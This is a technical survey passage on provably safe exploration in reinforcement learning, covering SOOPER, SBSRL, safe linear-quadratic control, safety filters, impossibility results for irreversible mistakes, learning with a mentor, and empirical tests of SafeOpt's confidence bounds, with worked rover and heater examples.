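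Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, checks safety at each step instead of certifying a policy before running it. The learner may propose any action, and the algorithm checks whether switching to its backup policy afterwards would still be safe. This check requires a pessimistic estimate of the backup policy's future safety cost.

To avoid searching for the worst plausible model, SOOPER simulates the backup policy on the mean model and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step:

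c(s, a) + λ · ‖σₙ(s, a)‖,

where σₙ(s, a) is the model's standard deviation after n episodes. Wendl and colleagues prove that the resulting total is at least the backup policy's cost under the worst plausible model if

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d) · β/σ.

Here γ is the discount factor, d is the number of state dimensions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and C̄ is the larger of the highest cost per step and a bound on the kernel.

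This penalty can be severe. With γ = 0.95, d = 4, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and C̄ = 1, λ is 1,140, so a model uncertainty of just 0.001 at every step adds about 23 to the discounted total, although the true total can never exceed 20. Halving the noise doubles the penalty, because the proof relies on noise to make the models harder to tell apart.

Let Q(sₜ, aₜ) be the pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action now and following the backup policy from then on. The learner carries out the action if

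(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) < b.

Suppose the budget is 10, the discount factor is 0.95 and the learner has accumulated a cost of 6 by step 10. Future costs are multiplied by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. If Q is 5, the sum is 6 + 2.99 = 8.99 and the learner explores. If Q is 8, the sum is 6 + 4.79 = 10.79 and it falls back. The learner can explore with any action whose Q is below about 6.7.

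Once the learner switches to the backup policy, it follows that policy for the rest of the episode. The prediction depends on this, so switching back and forth would invalidate it.

### A gap in the safety theorem

Wendl and colleagues prove that, if the confidence event holds, the expected cost of every episode is within the budget, whatever policy proposes the actions. The proof is by induction. At the start, the backup policy is within budget under every plausible model. If an action passes the test, its cost plus the backup policy's cost from the resulting state is also within budget on average, so the learner can safely switch to the backup policy at the next step.

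The difficulty comes from the words "on average". The learner falls back after an unlucky random move but may take another risk after a lucky one, so the risks can add up even when each test is correct.

For example, ignoring discounting, suppose a rover knows its dynamics perfectly, has a budget of 10 and faces a series of sandy slopes. If it hands over to its backup policy on firm ground, the total cost of the episode will be 8. On each slope it has a 10% chance of sliding into a hole, which brings the total to 26. Crossing a slope and then handing over has an expected total of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 26 = 9.8, which is within the budget, so the action passes. If the rover gets across, it is on firm ground again and the next slope passes the same test. After ten slopes, the chance that it has fallen into a hole is 65%, and the expected cost is about 19.7, nearly twice the budget.

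The induction does not cover this case because it treats the moment of switching as independent of where the rover landed. The rule keeps every episode within budget if nothing is random, but the theorem assumes Gaussian noise. ActSafe avoids the problem by checking a complete policy before the episode begins.

Keeping a running total would close the gap. The learner could add up how much each action raises the expected cost above that of switching to the backup policy at once, and stop exploring before the total exceeds the initial slack. In the example, crossing a slope adds 1.8 and the initial slack is 2, so the rover could cross one slope, with an expected cost of 9.8. How much the gap matters in practice depends on how much the backup policy's cost varies between the places where a random move may end. In Wendl and colleagues' own simulations, SOOPER stayed within budget.

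### The backup policy and the way back

SOOPER does not need ActSafe's separate exploration phase. It trains its policy in simulation, where switching to the backup policy ends the episode and gives a reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would still earn. The policy therefore learns to avoid switching when it can earn more by continuing. A bonus for visiting uncertain states drives exploration. Wendl and colleagues obtain regret of order Γ^(7/2) √N over N episodes, where Γ is the most information that the data could yield about the dynamics.

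The safety argument only requires the backup policy to be within budget from the start states, but this reward guarantee requires the backup policy's expected cost from every state to be no higher than that of the best safe policy. Suppose a rover with a budget of 10 has accumulated a cost of 5 when it reaches the rim of a crater. The best safe policy would add 2 to get past the rim, for a total of 7. If the backup policy would add 7, the total would be 12, so the learner switches to the backup policy before the rim and never uses the better route.

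SOOPER has a form of the return requirement. SafeMDP enters a state only if it can get back to its seed, and SOOPER goes only where its backup policy can take over safely enough. The backup policy need not drive the rover home, because the reset at the end of the episode does that. The rover can therefore enter the safe valley that SafeMDP's return test excludes if the backup policy parks there, but not if the policy would wear out the wheels on the slope trying to drive home.

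Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that when the assumption fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy safely reachable with the given backup policy. SafeMDP's theorem is similarly limited to R̄ε(S₀), the region the learner can certify from its seed. The designer also can't easily check the assumption, because it concerns costs under the true dynamics in states that may never have been visited.

The regret bound hides a further dependence on the backup policy. The learner cannot try an action that fails the test, so the proof relies on the backup policy to produce similar actions by chance. Its actions must therefore vary randomly, and the bound contains the factor

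p · (2πσₐ²)^(m/2) · exp(D²/(2σₐ²)),

where p bounds the probability density of the best policy's actions, σₐ is the spread of the backup policy's actions, m is their number of dimensions and D is the width of the action range. For a single action between −1 and 1, the factor is at least 1,900 if σₐ is 0.5. If σₐ is 0.1, it is above 10⁸⁰. A cautious backup policy that hardly varies its actions thus makes the reward guarantee meaningless for any realistic number of episodes.

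### Checking a finite sample of models

SBSRL, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the uncertainty penalty with a direct check on finitely many models. Before learning begins, it draws M models of the dynamics at random from the Gaussian process prior. With enough draws, at least one is likely to be within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. It is unknown which one, so SBSRL runs only policies that stay within a tightened budget under all M models.

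As data come in, SBSRL clips each sampled function to the current confidence intervals. If the intervals contain the true f, clipping never moves a function farther from f, so the sample that was within ζ of f stays within ζ.

The tightening makes up for the remaining error and equals

ζ · √d · T² · C / σ,

where C is the highest cost per step. With four state dimensions, 50 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 50,000ζ. SBSRL requires a starting policy whose cost is below the budget by some margin under every model that the prior allows. If that margin is 5, ζ must be below 0.0001, a thousandth of the noise.

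The number of samples is a greater obstacle. The theorem requires

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where B bounds how irregular the dynamics are and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even with φ set to zero, δ = 5% and d = 4, M is about 9,000 for B = 2 and about 200 million for B = 3. Far fewer samples were enough in the experiments, but the theorem does not cover those runs.

While exploring, the learner must choose policies whose predicted path is uncertain by at least a set amount. It can choose the policy that looks best for reward if that policy meets this requirement. Exploration ends when no certified policy meets it. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode is safe and the final policy is within ε of the best one in a limited class. The 2δ allows for two possible failures, either that the confidence intervals miss the true dynamics or that none of the samples are close to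 them.

The limited class contains the policies that the learner could reach from a safe starting policy by gradual changes while staying below the budget by a margin. If the starting policy and a better one pass a crater on opposite sides, gradually changing one into the other may produce policies that drive into it. SBSRL's policies are deterministic, so the learner cannot use the coin toss from the CMDP proofs.

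### Linear systems without resets

Resets become unnecessary if the effects of past actions fade by themselves. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic*, prove a guarantee for a single unbroken run of a linear system,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state, u is the control input, w is Gaussian noise, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The learner minimises a quadratic cost while keeping each linear constraint on the state and input satisfied with probability at least 1 − δ at every step.

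These proofs assume that the learner starts with a linear controller that stabilises the system and meets the constraints with some margin. Under such a controller, the effect of a disturbance fades over time. If it shrinks by 10% at each step, only about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. A stable linear system has no states from which the learner cannot return, so the return test excludes nothing.

The state of a linear system with Gaussian noise also has a simple distribution, which reduces the constraint to a limit on variance. For example, if a quantity varies around zero and must stay below 2 with probability 95%, its standard deviation can be at most 2/1.645, or about 1.22. The learner first picks the covariance matrix that would give the lowest cost under optimistic assumptions about A and B. It then mixes this matrix with the safe controller's, moving only as far from the safe one as it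 can while still passing a pessimistic test. Hutchinson and colleagues took this technique from safe bandits. It closely resembles the mixture policy in the CMDP proofs, but here the learner actually computes the mixture.

A bandit learner can adopt a new choice at once, but in the linear system the covariance takes time to adjust when the controller changes, and the constraints apply during that time too. The algorithm therefore shifts its target by only about 1/√T per step, where T is the number of steps in the run, and updates its estimates without the most recent data. Its regret is of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work on systems with several dimensions. For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

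Like Pfrommer and colleagues' guarantee, this one covers each step separately and not the whole run.

### Safety filters and long-run reward

Predictive controllers with a backup plan often serve as safety filters, which check the actions of an ordinary learning algorithm and replace the unsafe ones. A filter can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, according to a warning by As and colleagues. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance.

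The proof starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter allows every action that is certain to keep the system in this set and replaces any other action with one that is. The filter makes every policy safe and leaves policies that were already safe unchanged. The filtered environment therefore allows exactly the behaviour of all safe policies, including the best safe policy. It is also an ordinary MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs converges there too.

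This set can include states with no way back to the start, such as the valley that the rover can enter but not leave, as long as the rover can drive safely inside it forever. The filter is maximally permissive in this sense, unlike SafeMDP's return test.

The two claims about filters are compatible because they concern different filters. Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect filter already exists, and building one requires knowing which states each action could lead to. A learner that does not know its dynamics has to use a pessimistic filter, which blocks some safe actions. Ordinary reward-seeking algorithms are not designed to collect the data that would relax such a filter, which is why SafeOpt and ActSafe are designed to explore the edge of their certified sets.

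Their notion of safety also rules out Gaussian noise, because an action is acceptable only if every possible next state is safe. The theorem therefore cannot be combined directly with the proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER, SBSRL or the linear controller, which all assume Gaussian noise.

### Assumptions compared

The table lists what each method assumes for its safety argument. "Smoothness" includes Lipschitz constants and bounds on irregularity.

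| Method | Resets | Backup policy or safe seed | Known constants | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov regions | At every step | Controller that is safe in a starting region | Smoothness of the dynamics | Dynamics |
| Predictive control | None during safe operation | Controller for the region where each plan ends | Smoothness of the dynamics | Dynamics |
| MASE | Emergency stop from any state | The stop itself | Smoothness or known features of the cost | Cost only |
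| ActSafe | After each episode | At least one safe policy | Smoothness of dynamics and cost, noise level | Dynamics |
| SOOPER | After each episode | Policy within budget under every plausible model (for reward, also cheap from every state) | Smoothness of dynamics and cost, noise level | Dynamics |
| SBSRL | After each episode | Policy with a margin under every model the prior allows | Smoothness of the dynamics, noise level | Dynamics, plus one sampled model close to the truth |
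| Safe linear-quadratic control | None | Stabilising linear controller with a margin | Bound on A and B, noise covariance | Linear dynamics |
| Perfect safety filter | Every episode starts in the safe set | Safe replacement actions within the filter | None beyond the filter | None, but the filter must be exact |

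## Counterexamples and impossibility results for irreversible mistakes

All the methods compared above have some protection against permanent mistakes, such as a reset, a backup policy or a system that settles down by itself. Without such protection, a learner can fail badly even if it has no safety limit to respect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has 1,000 rounds. In a bandit problem, it loses at most 1 in reward from a bad choice and can choose again in the next round. But in an MDP, a bad first move can lose it nearly 1,000, because it may lead into a trap, a part of the MDP with low rewards and no exit.

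Most theory of exploration excludes traps by assuming that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that each state can be reached from every other under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that researchers treat this assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds for physical systems. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own.

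### Safety as the ability to get home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. Their learner does not know where its moves lead, but it has a belief that assigns a probability to each possible MDP. It explores from a home state until it is recalled at a random time. The exploration is safe if some return policy would then bring the learner home with probability at least 1 − δ. This δ covers the combined risk of wrong beliefs and unlucky moves, whereas Lu and Yi bound the two risks separately.

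They considered three simpler definitions and found a counterexample to each.

Safety is a property of the policy rather than of individual states and actions, because it can depend on how often the learner uses them. Suppose a rover's circular route from its base crosses a patch of sand, and each crossing has a 10% chance of leaving the rover permanently stuck. The rover completes two loops with probability 81% and three with probability 73%. If the designer requires at least an 80% chance of returning to base, a policy of driving two loops is safe and a policy of driving three is not, although both visit the same states and take the same actions.

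Although SafeMDP certifies states, this counterexample does not affect it, because each move has one known result. A certified return route therefore stays safe however often it is used. A list of permitted actions can also work for random moves if the designer accepts no risk, as with Oh and colleagues' perfect filter. The problem arises when moves are random and the designer tolerates some chance of failure, because each use of a risky action takes up part of the allowed risk.

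The next counterexample shows why the learner must know a way home. A rover is in a canyon with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and it does not know which is which. A return policy exists in either case, so a definition that required only its existence would call the canyon perfectly safe. But any return policy the rover can choose fails half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works well enough across all the MDPs in the belief. SafeMDP also meets this requirement, since it certifies the whole route before the learner sets off.

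Averaging the possible MDPs into one can also mislead. Suppose the rover's only way home is up a slope that is equally likely to be firm, in which case the rover always gets up, or loose, in which case it never does. In the average MDP, each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts bring the rover home with probability 99.9%. The true probability is 50% however often it tries. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise two earlier methods because they judge safety from a best estimate of this kind and ignore its uncertainty.

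### Why checking for a way home is hard

Deciding whether any policy meets Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem unless P = NP. The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "A or B or not C". In the MDP built from this puzzle, the learner leaves home and can return only through a series of checkpoints, one for each clause. Each checkpoint has three gates, one for each part of the clause, and a gate opens only if its part is true. The learner does not know the variables' values, and it has some chance of getting home only if some set of values opens a gate at every checkpoint. Finding out whether a safe policy exists therefore means solving the puzzle.

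The difficulty arises when many states share the same uncertainty. For example, one variable may control gates at many checkpoints. SafeMDP avoids this difficulty by accepting only routes on which it has certified every state separately, and an ordinary search of the map finds those routes quickly. A bandit learner doesn't face the difficulty because it doesn't need a route.

Moldovan and Abbeel replace their own constraint with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the average MDP but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. For a move that works in some of the possible MDPs and fails in the others, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), where q is the total probability of the MDPs in which it works. Suppose the rover's slope is now firm with probability 0.9. The penalty is 0.18 per attempt, and the expected number of attempts in the average MDP is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The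 guaranteed probability of getting home is therefore 1 − 1.11 × 0.18 = 0.8, while the true probability is 0.9. The stricter constraint doubles the apparent risk from 0.1 to 0.2, so a designer who required an 85% chance of getting home would rule out the slope even though it meets that requirement.

The learner plans in two steps. It first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the highest guaranteed probability of getting home from every state. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the most informative exploration policy that keeps this probability high enough on average at the time of recall. It replans after every move, with its current position as the new home, so the constraint limits the risk of each plan but not the total risk over a long run. Similarly, a constant interval width in SafeOpt limits only the risk per round.

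### Heaven or Hell

This method depends on the initial belief, which planning cannot replace. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The learner chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with high reward forever and the other to a state with low reward forever. The learner cannot work out which is which from anything it observes beforehand.

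Suppose one of two actions leads permanently to Heaven, where the reward is 1 per round, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where it is 0. The learner doesn't know which is which and picks the first action with probability p. Over T rounds, its expected loss is p(T − 1) if the first action leads to Hell and (1 − p)(T − 1) if the second does. These add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. Over 1,000 rounds, every learner therefore has an expected loss of at least 499.5 in at least one of the two cases. In a bandit problem with the same two rewards, the learner could try both actions and lose only 1.

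Some theoretical work avoids this result by comparing the learner only with the best it could still do from its present state. A learner in Hell then counts as optimal, because no action there would earn more. But even this modest goal is dangerous if a learner eventually achieves it in every environment a computer could simulate. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, with probability 1, such a learner is either destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The paper calls a learner that has lost this ability incapacitated.

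The theorem holds because a learner that must succeed in every environment can never stop exploring. If it gives up on a course of action after 50 attempts, its data still fit some environment in which the 51st would have brought the highest possible reward forever. If every attempt carries the same small risk of destroying the learner, one eventually will. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever, since a learner that found one could stop exploring.

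The theorem covers only learners that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. SafeOpt rules out most computable environments by assuming that rewards vary smoothly, and SafeMDP also assumes that the state each action leads to is known. These assumptions make their guarantees possible.

### Irreparable losses in a bandit

Liaw and Plaut study a bandit problem in which the learner receives an input each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The learner is given one input at which committing is worthwhile, and a bound L on how much the reward can change per unit of distance between inputs.

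Suppose every input lies at distance T from the familiar one, where T is the number of rounds. Committing might earn 1 in each round or lose LT − 1 at once. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a learner that commits even once risks losing 999, while one that always abstains may miss out on 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that shrinks to zero in this case. They also prove that an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough.

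This also affects the CMDP algorithms that stay within budget in every episode. Liaw and Plaut observe that these algorithms rely on bounded violations and a safe policy with a known margin. Together, these let a learner try a risky policy with a small, fixed probability, as Zuo and Stradi's learner does with its coin toss. If the possible loss is unbounded, no fixed probability is small enough to keep the learner within budget.

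Caution still works when familiar inputs keep turning up. For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average loss of Liaw and Plaut's algorithm shrinks to zero. The algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and not where its data already show that committing is harmful.

### Asking a mentor

A learner facing Heaven or Hell could also ask someone who knows the answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often it would have to ask. In each round the learner sees an input, such as a patient's X-ray, and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability that the action causes no catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product

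μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

Standard bandit theory would add the payoffs μₜ, each round's probability of avoiding catastrophe, instead of multiplying them. Their average can be high even when small risks have accumulated and made catastrophe almost certain. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds minus the learner's on the same inputs. They want both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The learner never observes μₜ, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

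Their first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, into many equal sections, in each of which one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner identify it in the next. Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and picks the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. If the risk changes by at most 1 per unit of input, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of only 0.0025%, but over 450,000 such rounds the learner's chance of survival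 falls to about 0.001%.

The number of sections can be neither too small nor too large. With only 1,000, the learner could ask about each one. With a million, each section would be so narrow that the risk could hardly rise within it, and even a learner that was wrong in every round would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving.

### When a learner can ask less and less

Plaut and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which both the regret and the share of questions go to zero:

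- **The mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn.** Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the policies in the class can produce.
- **Advice carries over to similar inputs.** Using the mentor's action for one input on another raises the risk by at most L times the distance between them. Advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

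The first condition excludes the construction with ever more sections, because the number of possible answer patterns in that construction grows without limit. Some form of the second condition is also necessary. Without it, a single departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, and no algorithm can avoid every departure while asking the mentor in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

The algorithm queries the mentor in a small, random share of rounds and uses the answers to give more weight to policies that predict the mentor well, which keeps its mistakes rare. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take, which limits the harm from any remaining mistake. For one-dimensional inputs, the regret is of order T^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms and constants, and the rate worsens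 as dimensions are added. The algorithm does not need L as an input, but it must be able to measure distances between inputs.

### Reward in an MDP without resets

A rover could avoid catastrophe by staying parked, but a useful rover also has to earn reward. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to MDPs that have traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the learner's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state, so if the learner goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, the comparison counts the reward the learner loses in every later round.

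The second condition now applies to transitions between states. If the learner copies advice from a state at distance x, its probability of reaching any set of next states differs by at most Lx from the probability under the mentor's own action. The sum of these differences bounds the chance that the learner ends up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. A single departure may lead to a trap and a loss of up to T, so the expected loss is roughly T times the total chance of a departure.

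To keep the average loss small, the total chance of a departure has to shrink as the number of steps, T, grows. For one-dimensional states, Plaut and colleagues reduce this chance to order T^(−1/4), which gives a total loss of order T^(3/4). In a run of a million steps, the chance is about 3% and the total loss about 32,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

They acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. The mentor must also be available at every step, and the learner must fully observe the state.

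### Other kinds of help

A learner that only imitates its mentor cannot be expected to do better than the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) bounds the learner's loss relative to the best possible policy by letting the learner delegate individual actions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability in every state. In a bandit problem, where there are no traps, even an advisor who acts at random meets these conditions. Always delegating to such an advisor would yield little reward, so the learner has to work out which of the safe actions is best.

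Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the MDP and the advisor. It acts on its own only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take the same action. Since the advisor never enters traps, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. The learner discards hypotheses that become very unlikely, so it has a small risk of discarding the true one.

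*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) presents a method in which the learner requests trial runs of a policy it specifies. For a large class of MDPs, the number of trial steps grows only as log T. But Plaut and colleagues point out that both the regret and the number of trial steps grow in proportion to T in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

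Cohen and colleagues propose a learner called Mentee, which defers to a mentor whenever it expects to learn enough from watching. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee got more reward than this mentor and three learners that explored for themselves, and it deferred in about 7% of steps. However, only its exploration is safe, so it may still generalise wrongly and enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

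The table gives the amount of help over T steps, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and any dependence on the size of the problem. For Kosoy's result, T stands for 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon under a discount factor γ.

| Method | Form of help | Amount of help | At T = 1 million | What the learner approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), one dimension | Mentor shows an action | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
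| Plaut and colleagues (2025), one dimension | Mentor shows an action | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | Mentor's reward |
| Kosoy | Advisor takes an action | T^(1/4) | 32 | Best possible reward |
| Maillard and colleagues | Trial runs | log T | 14 | Best possible reward, in a large class of MDPs |
| Cohen and colleagues | Mentor takes an action | Share falls to zero, with no stated rate | – | At least the mentor's reward |

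The small numbers for Kosoy and Maillard and colleagues depend on the set of states being finite. Kosoy's bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so with 100 hypotheses the figure rises from 32 to about 32,000.

A learner can also get help after a mistake. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) considers cases such as a robot arm pushing an object out of its reach, where the learner can call a person to reset the scene. Resetting restores the conditions of episodic learning, but it cannot undo a crash that destroys the robot.

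### Mentors and safe seeds

One could reply that a mentor is only a safe seed supplied on demand. A learner that asked at every step would run the mentor's policy, just as a CMDP learner runs π₀ when it is unsure. The mentor must also be safe already. Asking does not help if the mentor doesn't know which action leads to Hell, so the mentor must have the necessary knowledge instead of the learner.

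A mentor is still useful because nobody has to write down the safe policy in advance. Kosoy argues that people's knowledge of a task is often partly intuitive and hard to formalise, which makes it easier to demonstrate than to specify. Plaut and colleagues' learners also need no safety margin, measured costs or resets, all of which Liu and colleagues' CMDP learner requires. A mentor can even give a learner access to states that SafeMDP's rules exclude. In the four-state example, a mentor who knew the loop could end the deadlock by showing the learner the move from B to C. The same mentor could lead the learner into the safe valley that has no way back.

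However, Kosoy's advisor must avoid traps in every state, including states it would never have reached alone. Some methods instead let a person veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the person can recognise the danger, but doubt that people always can. A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may then fail to see the danger when a machine proposes it.

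The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's in that no δ chosen in advance bounds the risk of failure over all rounds. In the mentor theorems, the risk depends on the length of the run and how often the learner asks the mentor for help, and it adds to the mentor's own risk of failure.

Questions also take up the mentor's time. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for learning when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, starts from the observation that expert help is often expensive. For a Mars rover, the communication delay alone, which Moldovan and Abbeel put at 16.6 minutes, could be prohibitive. If the rover's state is its two-dimensional position on a map, the 2025 bound allows on the order of 100,000 questions in a million steps, and waiting for the answers would take more than three years.

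## Tests of the assumptions behind the confidence bounds

A learner without a mentor must rely on its own confidence intervals, and every guarantee that uses such intervals, starting with SafeOpt's, assumes that they contain the true values. Researchers have tested this assumption in bandit problems, where it is easiest to satisfy, and found that it can fail even there. When a guarantee does not hold for a bandit, little of it carries over to an MDP learner.

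### The norm bound

In methods based on Gaussian processes, the width of the intervals depends on B, the bound on how irregular the unknown function f may be. B limits the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of the functions one can build by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred on different options. If f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its norm ‖f‖ satisfies

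‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm is large when f changes sharply between options that the kernel treats as similar. If two options have a kernel value of 0.9, a function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, but one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 4.47. With a kernel value of 0.99, the second function's norm is at least 14.1.

The bound B directly affects the width of every interval. In a modern form that a computer can evaluate from the data, the half-width at option x is

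[B + (R/√λ) · √(2 log(det(I + K/λ)/δ))] · σ(x),

where R bounds the spread of the noise and the other symbols have the same meaning as in SafeOpt. If B is too small, the intervals are too narrow and δ no longer limits the risk.

Measurements can show that B is too small but never that it is large enough, because f may always have a sharp spike where no measurement was taken. B therefore has to come from prior knowledge. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known ways of expressing the norm and finds none that engineers could use to choose B. For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy in which rapid oscillations count most. This helps in understanding the norm, but an engineer who knows how quickly a radiator heats a room still cannot tell whether B should be 2 or 20.

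Fiedler and colleagues report that all implementations of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of used a rule of thumb to set the width of the confidence bounds. The usual choice is a constant width of two to four standard deviations.

### How often a wrong bound leads to violations

Fiedler and colleagues tested these choices on artificial functions of one variable with a known norm of 10. They first checked the intervals alone. For each of 100 functions, they generated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process to each set and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the fitted mean everywhere. On average, the function went outside these intervals in 27% of cases, and the rate varied greatly between functions. They took the measurements between 0 and 1 but checked the intervals from −2 to 2, so many of the failures may have occurred where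 there were no data.

An interval that misses the true value does harm only if it leads the learner to an unsafe option. They therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with safety thresholds that made part of each function's range unsafe. δ was 1% in the runs where the formula set the interval's width. Performance is the value of the option the algorithm finally recommends, scaled from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

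| Interval width | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs "not started" | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

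SafeOpt's theorem bounds the risk of a violation at δ for every function whose norm is within B, so the worst function matters more than the average. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate of 0.86% is below the permitted 1%, but about one run in seven on the worst of these functions has a violation.

The correct bound prevented all violations, but it also stopped many runs from exploring. "Not started" presumably means that the algorithm never certified anything beyond its seed. Suppose the standard deviation at the seed is 1 before any data and the noise variance λ is 0.01. One measurement reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1. Even without the noise term, the pessimistic estimate is then about 1 below the measured value with B = 10, and about 2 below with B = 20. If the seed is only 0.5 above the threshold, the learner cannot certify any neighbour yet. It can measure the seed again,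 but halving the gap between the estimate and the measured value takes four measurements in total, and quartering it takes sixteen.

A user therefore cannot simply choose a very large B to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody can say what counts as a large B for a given problem.

The kernel can also be wrong. Its length scale sets how far apart two options can be and still have similar values. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, violations occurred even though the learner used the norm of the true function as B. With the squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, a length scale that is too long may put the true function outside the RKHS, in which case no B is large enough.

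These are artificial functions, and real tasks may be easier. SafeOpt has worked well in several robot experiments with a fixed width. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from both kinds of evidence that in practice such algorithms produce "cautious" behaviour and do not ensure hard safety constraints. Cautious behaviour may be enough when a failed trial wastes an afternoon, but not when it destroys the robot.

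### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

Their own remedy, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. An option x becomes safe if an earlier measurement y at some option x′ satisfies

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a heater setting scores 56, the error is at most 1 point, the score changes by at most 2 points per notch and the threshold is 50. Every setting within 2.5 notches is then safe.

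LoSBO's guarantee holds with certainty, so it has no failure probability δ. The Gaussian process still suggests which safe option to try next, but a poor model can only slow the search. Users can therefore adjust the interval width freely, which would be dangerous in SafeOpt. In the tests on 100 functions, LoSBO had no safety violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached 90.9% performance, the best of all the methods. It has no counterpart to SafeOpt's exploration theorem, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases.

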